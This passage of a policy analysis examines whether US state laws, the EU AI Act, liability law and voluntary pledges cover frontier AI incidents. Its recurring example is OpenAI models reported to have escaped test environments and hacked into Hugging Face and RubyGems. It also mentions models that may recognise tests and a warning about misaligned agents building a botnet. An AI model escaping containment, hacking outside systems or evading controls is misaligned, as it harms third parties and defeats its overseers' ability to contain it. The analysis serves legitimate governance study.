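None of the three American state laws expressly lets an official order a developer to fix or switch off a model because it is dangerous. An attorney general may seek a penalty before anyone is hurt, but only if the company has broken a rule. In November, Governor Newsom's administration asked for the power to suspend dangerous models, which suggests it did not think it already had that power. No federal statute written for AI gives such a power either.

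Since 2 August, the European Commission has had the power to inspect AI models and block their access to the market, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

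These powers fit a product on sale much better than a model in a laboratory, since withdrawing a model from the market achieves little if it was never released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised a related difficulty with Soares, which is that a provider can say it has shut the offending model down and is now using another. He wants regulators to specify which measures they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Such an order would have been useful last summer, but whether the Commission could have issued one for an unreleased model is disputed.

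### The Hugging Face break-in under three sets of rules

The table gives the reporting duties OpenAI would have faced if the RAISE Act had already been in force at the time of July's break-in, assuming the models involved were above the compute thresholds.

| | When is a report due? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | If a model deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
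| New York RAISE Act | On the same test, for a model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 72 hours | AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | If the event is a "serious incident" and the model is within the Act's scope | "Without undue delay"; five days under the code for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office |

Under California's SB 53, whether the developer had to report the incident depends on whether the model "deceived" it, because the other kinds of reportable incident involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and none occurred. A model that leaves its test environment has defeated a control but has not necessarily deceived anyone. If it did deceive its developer, the company could reply that the deception happened during a test. That argument seems weak, since the exception covers only tests designed to provoke such behavior,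 and a test of hacking skill has a different purpose. The company could still deny that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 therefore probably did not clearly require a report of one of the year's most widely discussed AI incidents.

The state laws provide two weaker ways for officials to learn of the incident. The quarterly summary of risks from internal use might mention it, if testing counts as internal use. If OpenAI had published a containment measure in its framework and then not applied it, California's attorney general could seek a penalty.

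Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required the Hugging Face incident to be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI filed a serious incident report, apparently about this incident, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report.

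OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv treats this as a breach of the Act, but says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. In September, about four months after the incident, Euractiv described it as recently discovered. A reporting deadline of three or fifteen days is little help if it runs from when the company notices the incident.

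Fischer and Presta (2026) concluded in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. That is a fair description of the American position. In Europe, the company decides first, and the Commission can then ask it questions.

### The EU inquiry and the research exemption

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules and had sent requests for information. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The first went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

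On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. By 6 December, it had announced no finding against either company.

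The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the model goes on the market or into service, so the Commission would have to deal with this exemption before it could find a breach. The Act's recitals extend the exemption to "product-oriented" research, so it isn't only for universities. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." He called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both Scannell and an unnamed Commission official, who accepted that the AI Office won't enforce the Act in the testing phase. In the official's view, the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging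 Face, which has customers there. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison doesn't supply a legal rule. Under the Act, the question is whether a company has placed a model on the market or put it into service, and both phrases describe deliberate acts. The Act also denies the exemption to testing "in real world conditions," which could help the Commission, but these tests were supposed to be sealed off. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model that its developer is still testing.

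The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page says that research and development before release is not subject to the Act. Yet the Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, starting with the large pre-training run. That reading was not new, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) had described it a year earlier. The two statements can be reconciled if the duties extend back to the training of a model that is put on the market, but do not cover a model that never leaves the laboratory.

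On that reading, the result depends on facts about each model. The Commission's case is strongest if the escaped model was already a product, or if the company had integrated it into tools its staff relied on. Andrš argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. The case is weakest for a research model that the company used only in tests, and the model with the broadest role at Hugging Face may have been one of those. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. This less ambitious theory concerns the company's preparation rather than the model's escape, but it would still have to overcome the exemption.

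If the lawyers who favor the exemption are right, a developer would have fewer duties under European law for a dangerous model it kept in-house than for a less dangerous one it sold. Legislators thinking about products on a market may never have considered this. Scannell told Euronews that the law "never envisaged" such escapes.

### Don't other laws already apply?

In the United States, plaintiffs and regulators have turned to general laws faster than to AI-specific ones. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer-crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. These actions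 suggest that existing law already covers some of what AI companies do.

Each of these laws covers only part of the problem. Computer-crime statutes generally punish someone who knowingly enters a system without permission, and courts have yet to settle whether a company "knowingly" does what its model did unasked. Tort law lets an injured party claim compensation, but that party must first find out who caused the damage. RubyGems dealt with its malicious files in May, but OpenAI did not publicly confirm its part until September. Gori noted that under European product liability law, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will, and a court would then have to decide whether that argument is enough or whether to examine what the company did to prevent it. Export controls concern where chips and technology go and who receives them, so a developer can comply with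 them and still run a poorly contained test in its own country.

Consumer protection law is the best counterexample to the fourth premise. The FTC can act against an unfair practice before consumers are injured if the practice is "likely to cause" them substantial injury, and it might argue that careless containment qualifies. But the victims last summer were mostly organizations, and no court has tested the link between a faulty test environment and a consumer's injury. The United States may already have the power to demand correction before harm, but it would take litigation to establish that.

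### What would count as adequate?

*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen said in October that Europe's existing rules are perfectly adequate for rogue agents. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that current safeguards are "entirely inadequate." The Commission's position is unclear. Its spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, within days, the Commission joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. These positions are compatible if the Commission meant that other countries need what Europe already has, but that would make the dispute over the exemption even more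 important.

Skeptics of new regulation can fairly point out that there is no agreed measure of whether existing law is adequate. The number of laws is a poor indicator of safety, and a year without a disaster may reflect good rules or good luck. Bank supervisors can at least debate a specific number, the ratio of a bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets, though problems still catch them by surprise. Frontier AI has no equivalent. Governments also want different things from regulation, so a rule that looks adequate to one may look reckless or stifling to another.

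This objection defeats any claim that regulation falls short by a known amount. It is less effective against the narrower finding that the laws miss risks they name. SB 53 names loss of control as a risk, yet it may not require a report when models break out of a test and into another company's systems. One can see this mismatch between the law's aim and its wording without knowing the ideal level of regulation.

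An observer could also collect some useful measures now, such as how many days passed before an authority learned of an incident, what share of known incidents the developer reported without prompting, and whether any official could have ordered a fix. For RubyGems, the public record suggests a delay of around four months and no formal report to Brussels. According to Euronews, the experts who advise the Commission worry that many other incidents go unreported. If they are right, figures based on known cases would make the current system look better than it is. Such figures also can't show whether faster reporting would have prevented the next break-in or been worth the cost.

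## Why not rely on companies, courts and markets?

The case for regulating frontier AI is that the other pressures on developers are too weak to keep them careful. Companies have their own reasons to avoid disasters, customers can switch to a competitor, and courts can make a company pay for harm. If these pressures were strong enough, gaps in the law would matter less.

### Why the ordinary pressures may fail

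Much of the harm from frontier AI falls on people outside the company developing it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to clean up, though it had no say in how OpenAI ran its test. Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn a developer $200 million but carry a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage to other people. The expected damage is $1 billion, five times the gain, but early release is still profitable for the developer unless it expects to bear at least a fifth of the damage.

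The break-in did little damage, but one executive at a rival company, Amodei (2026), worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* about what could follow. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Outsiders also can't see the risk. A customer can compare two models' prices and coding ability in an afternoon but can't tell which developer tested more thoroughly, so thorough testing earns a developer little extra. People who never use the product know even less. Herbosch mentions a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the EU's AI Office.

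Competition then puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. Suppose two equal developers, A and B, compete for a market worth $10 billion. They split it evenly if they release at the same time, but if only one cuts its testing, it releases first and takes $8 billion. Each developer that cuts testing also lowers both companies' expected profits by $2 billion, because it makes an accident more likely and an accident would turn the public against the whole industry. The figures are invented. Each cell gives A's profit and then B's, in billions of dollars.

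| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A cuts testing | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests fully, A earns 6 by cutting tests and 5 by testing. If B cuts, A earns 1 by cutting and nothing by testing. A therefore does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, although they would earn 5 each if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table doesn't include the losses of outsiders. A penalty of more than $1 billion for cutting tests would make testing the better choice in every case. Both companies would then earn 5 each instead of 1, which is why a developer can sincerely ask for a law that binds it.

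Real developers are less trapped than those in the example. They compete repeatedly, so they can respond to a rival's carelessness in the next round if they can observe it. A good reputation can also encourage testing, as the penalty does. In the example, testing would be the better choice if a reputation for care were worth more than $1 billion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it.

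Finally, compensation can't undo some harms, such as deaths. Many industries that harm strangers manage with lawsuits and gradual correction, because each accident is small enough to learn from. The argument for rules that apply before an accident is strongest where the first accident could be enormous.

### What company safety frameworks promised

Companies' own safety frameworks are the best evidence on whether reputation is enough. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

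The policy used if-then commitments. If a model reached a set level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards. If it couldn't put them in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with pushing it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company activated stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it reported only small lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late.

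In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pause commitment, giving several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The federal government had not acted as the company had hoped. Some safeguards were also beyond any single company, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible."

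Anthropic eased its safety restrictions mainly because of competition. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged a company from admitting it had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to pause.

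Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections whatever its rivals do. Stronger measures, such as security against theft by most governments, are now recommendations for the whole industry. The company also publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on its models.

The new policy still promises to delay very capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every close competitor can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation in the payoff table and the one where a promise would be worth most.

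*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund were more forgiving. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and pointed out that a footnote in earlier versions of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was moving ahead without equivalent ones. They preferred honesty about this to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they warned that Anthropic still largely assesses itself, and that other companies might weaken their commitments without disclosing more in return.

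The replacement has produced some results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes limits of the company's own safety argument, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. In October, the company declared one of its goals complete almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It had built an automated system to look for ways around its biological-weapons filters and compared the results with what outside participants found in its bug bounty programs.

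On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. It based this on expected future models rather than current ones, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). On November 30, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

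Anthropic slowed down nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so, and OpenAI paused some training this autumn after an internal model got limited internet access. Competition evidently doesn't rule out caution, and anyone who uses the payoff table as a prediction has to explain these pauses. But each company chose when to stop and can start again without anyone's permission. Companies' pledges to governments raise the same problem. Amodei himself doesn't think the Race to the Top is enough, since he also called for legislation in the essay that announced the delay.

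### Could the courts do it?

Suppose a criminal uses a model's help to make a pathogen, and the victims' families sue the developer for negligence. They have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the deaths and a loss the law recognizes. The duty is open to argument, because courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime. To prove carelessness, the families need the company's internal test records, which a court can order it to hand over, and experts who can say what a reasonable developer would have done. If the whole industry has cut its testing, the developer will argue that its rivals did no better, though a court may decide that they were all careless.

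The claim would most likely fail on causation. The families must show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's failure. The developer can reply that the criminal could have used a rival's model or a textbook. If another firm built the product on top of the model, the two companies will blame each other. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks how anyone would separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company deploying it.

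Since January, defendants in California have been unable to escape a claim by arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm," so a developer cannot blame a model that acted without instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit over the Hugging Face break-in relies on this law. The plaintiff, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly," as the computer-crime statute requires. It alleges that OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026), and a court that issued such an order would be doing part of a regulator's job.

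Other states would have to adapt older doctrines. Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs, so a court might treat an AI agent as a kind of employee. But *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, notes that this rule applies only when the employee has committed a tort, or civil wrong. An AI system has no legal duties to breach. According to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026), Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question.

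Even a plaintiff who wins can collect only what the company has. Suppose a developer could pay at most $50 billion and runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $500 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a twentieth of the incentive it should have to avoid the harm. This problem arises only with the very largest disasters. A company with OpenAI's revenue could pay for $1 billion in damage, which is SB 53's damage threshold for catastrophic risk.

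Strict liability would make a developer pay for the harm its model causes even if it had been careful, as the law already does for blasting with explosives. The families would no longer need to prove carelessness, so it would matter less that outsiders can't see inside the company. The developer would also have a reason to consider whether to release the model at all. But the families would still have to prove causation, and a bankrupt company couldn't pay. Strict liability would also be a heavy burden on developers who publish their models' weights, since they can't control what others do with them.

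Compulsory insurance would cover a bankrupt developer's victims up to the policy limit. An insurer that charged careless developers more would also do some of a regulator's work. Lorica doubts that such a market could function while insurers have so little history from which to price the risk, though he thinks independent testing could help them. Unlike car insurers, who have millions of past accidents to go by, frontier AI insurers would have almost none. One flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once.

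Lawsuits work best for moderate, traceable harms, such as the 2026 break-ins after OpenAI admitted responsibility for them, and worst for the mass-casualty attacks that frontier laws are meant to address. Amodei argues for adding regulation to existing liability, and he doesn't want compliance with an AI law to shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

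### The case against new rules

An opponent of regulation can accept all of this and still think that governments would make things worse. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, defends "permissionless innovation," in which the state enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) disagree with him but explain his view's appeal. Heavy regulation of nuclear power arguably deprived the world of cheap, clean energy, and they think that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a rule that delays AI progress by a year will also lead to deaths, although nobody will be able to identify the people who died because of it.

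Early rules can also target the wrong thing. In 1992, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness because its frontier duties apply to "models." Caputo observed in early 2025 that systems and agents built from models might be replacing them as the main source of risk. Once a rule exists, companies and officials organize their work around it, which makes it slow and expensive to change.

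Some rules, however, depend on prediction much more than others. Setting a compute threshold requires predicting how developers will make progress, while a duty to keep hacking tests off the live internet will make sense as long as developers run such tests. Winter and Bullock also argue that Thierer's position depends on doubting that AI will become very powerful, since hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market.

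Another objection is that compliance costs protect incumbents, as David Sacks argued about the lower compute threshold. A safety and legal team that costs $10 million a year takes 0.025% of revenue at a company that earns $40 billion, but 20% at a startup that earns $50 million. The volume of legislation makes this worse. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). Large companies can also lobby for rules that suit them.

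However, most of those bills deal with matters such as deepfakes and biased decisions and have nothing to do with frontier developers. The three state frontier laws also exempt a startup of that size from their heaviest duties. The objection would be much stronger against a rule without that exemption.

China is a harder problem because American law doesn't bind Chinese developers in China, and they already produce models near the frontier. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* explains that if the United States paused alone, the danger might come from Chinese models instead, which would catch up with American ones and eventually overtake them. Anthropic made a similar argument about competing companies when it dropped its pause commitment.

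Amodei proposes slowing China down with export controls on chips and measures against copying American models, while negotiating with Beijing where possible. He also thinks the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. The case for a pause depends heavily on whether he is right about the lead, but the case for ordinary safety duties depends on it much less. A model that escapes from a test in San Francisco can harm Americans whatever Beijing does, and better protection of model weights makes them harder for Chinese spies to steal.

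The last objection is that existing law for each sector is enough. Lorica, who considers the odds of an AI catastrophe relatively low, would by default apply existing law to AI in each industry. A medical regulator knows far more about diagnostic software than a new AI agency would, and an error in a hospital differs from an error in a bank. This argument is persuasive for products, but no sector regulator is responsible for a model that escapes during testing. Lorica seems to accept this, since he supports concrete security requirements for training, monitoring for unauthorized activity by agents, and duties to report serious incidents with internal models.

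### Prepare now, regulate later?

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course in which governments avoid heavy rules for now but prepare to write good ones. They call this "radical optionality" because it keeps as many options open as possible. They assume that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what form the change will take. They also assume that governments will inevitably oversee AI because of its military uses, and that competent institutions take years to build.

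Under Winter and Bullock's proposal, a government would require developers to report on their models and would protect whistleblowers. It would hire people who can test models, share information with allies and publish voluntary security standards. Legislators would let agencies update legal definitions without a new statute. But the government would not yet set a limit on how dangerous a model may be. The proposal is "radical" in how much it would spend. They would have governments do virtually anything that slightly improves the odds of the transition going well, even if there is a 95% chance that the money for a given measure is wasted. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible.

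California's and New York's laws already resemble this plan, but they lack its funding. An advantage of the plan is that people can support it even if they disagree about the danger. A skeptic could object that an agency with inspectors and flexible powers will find reasons to use them.

The opposite objection, that governments could regulate too late, is more serious. Winter and Bullock would regulate once it "becomes clear" that regulation is necessary, but it may never become clear. Anthropic had full access to its own models and still couldn't tell whether they had crossed its biological threshold. If test results stay ambiguous while models improve, a government that waits for clarity will wait indefinitely. Even with clear evidence, legislation takes time. Amodei complained in June that AI moves at "a lightning pace" and legislation very slowly, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says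 government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Winter and Bullock accept that preparation could stop being enough if transformative AI were imminent and dire risks to the public were appearing. One clear sign would be an official who knows that a model is dangerous but has no legal power to act. Another would be a law whose timetable lags behind the risk. The 6 to 12 months in Amodei's botnet warning end in September 2027, but the first Illinois audits come in 2028. If he is even roughly right, the evidence from those audits will arrive too late to shape the response. Governments could also defer the rules without building the capacity to regulate, which would reduce the strategy to ordinary delay.

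*Radical Optionality* appeared in April 2026, before the RubyGems and Hugging Face break-ins. Those incidents are enough evidence to write rules now on how developers contain models during tests and how soon they report an escape. Even Lorica, a skeptic, supports such rules. Waiting is easier to defend when the rule would limit how capable a model may be before its developer has to stop, because nobody can yet measure the danger well enough to set that limit.

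## What have voluntary agreements achieved?

Because Congress has not agreed on a frontier AI law, presidents of both parties have asked developers for promises. Some of these promises changed what companies did, and a few later became law, but no government has penalized a company for breaking one of them.

### The White House pledges of 2023

In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for what they built, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July, those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, made eight promises. They would have their own staff and outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model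 weights and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-made content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study social risks and apply AI to problems such as cancer. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of July 2023, so they hardly affected the products then on sale. No official was responsible for checking compliance. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues. Three months later, President Biden's executive order turned some of the promises into a reporting requirement. President Trump revoked that order and then told officials to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.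 Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. After that, the government was no longer interested in holding companies to their pledges.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, outside researchers Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises, using what the companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

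A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights well and published nothing about it. The study measured what outsiders could confirm, and they could confirm almost nothing about the security promise. A high score is also weak evidence that a company is careful. OpenAI led the ranking in 2025, and in 2026 its models broke into RubyGems and Hugging Face. The New York Times has since reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

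### What the Seoul signatories promised

In May 2024, Britain and South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul at which sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all." No American state law requires a company to stop in that situation. But each company set its own thresholds, so each decided how much the promise would restrict it.

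The public could easily check whether a company had published a framework by the Paris summit. Several leading developers had, though xAI had only a draft, and some signatories missed the deadline. GovAI counted twelve developers with frameworks in early 2026, so at least eight of the twenty signatories still had none.

Other promises led to disputes that nobody could settle. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published its first safety document for it about three weeks later. That August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. No government ruled on the dispute, because the signatories of the Seoul commitments had not given any government that role. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February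 2026, which was very close to the halt it had promised in Seoul, it faced criticism but no penalty.

The Seoul summit probably had its main effect through legislation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the summit, but it spread the practice to companies that had none. California's legislators could therefore write SB 53 to require a document that many developers were already producing.

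### Letting government experts test the models

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The center announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A mid-2026 CSIS list of companies with agreements did not include Meta.

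Under these agreements, government employees examine the model itself rather than relying on the company's description of it. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the center's testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent could, about half the time, take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

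That was an easy case because the company had good reason to want the flaws fixed. It would be harder if the testers thought a model too dangerous to release and the company disagreed. The center could advise against release, but under the agreements the company would make the decision.

A company can also be slow to provide access. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, several developers agreed to government testing. Politico reported the following April that the British institute had still been unable to test most of the leading models before release.

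The Trump administration has tried to make early access routine. An executive order in June 2026 invited companies to give the government access to frontier models for thirty days before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the White House agreed a voluntary framework with the largest companies but kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers. Companies that haven't seen the rules can't plan for them, and outsiders can't check whether anyone follows them.

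### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 pledges, did not sign. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, not machines far cleverer than people. Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

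Trump posted the text on his social media site: one page of commitments and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking into or entering systems in unintended ways
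- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company deals with the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

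On paper, this addresses last summer's break-ins more directly than SB 53 does. The controls apply during training, and a model that hacks an outside company has defeated them, whether or not it deceived anyone or caused an injury. But the companies decide which controls are adequate. The auditor's findings go to the board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public. The auditors' independence is also in question. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors, though her own firm sells such assessments.

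The voluntary AI safety accord that Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson announced has no penalties. Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments, and Trump called it "morally binding." Safety advocates replied that morally binding does not mean enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

Trump expected the companies to comply. He said their businesses were at stake if something went wrong, and "They're really going to be policing each other," as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. But a company can only police a rival if it can see what the rival is doing, and the accord gives the signatories no right to inspect one another. Each can choose what to reveal at the regular meetings. The companies also already faced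 this threat to their businesses before the accord, and it didn't prevent the break-ins.

The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. David Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, Basu reported. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord only "a start."

### The SI Force and its deadlines

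Within days, Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force or SI Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it asked the president's council of science advisers to report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the adoption of its charter started a 120-day period for answering these questions, which ends around 12 February 2027.

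Unlike the 2023 pledges, the accord has a task force of senior officials who follow up. On 3 December, the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates, which the White House published that evening. The table lists the dates reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), with an assessment of what someone outside the company could confirm.

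| Deadline | Commitment | What could an outsider confirm? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That a team exists, if the company describes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the company announced one, and what it contains |
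| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the committee met, if the company says so |

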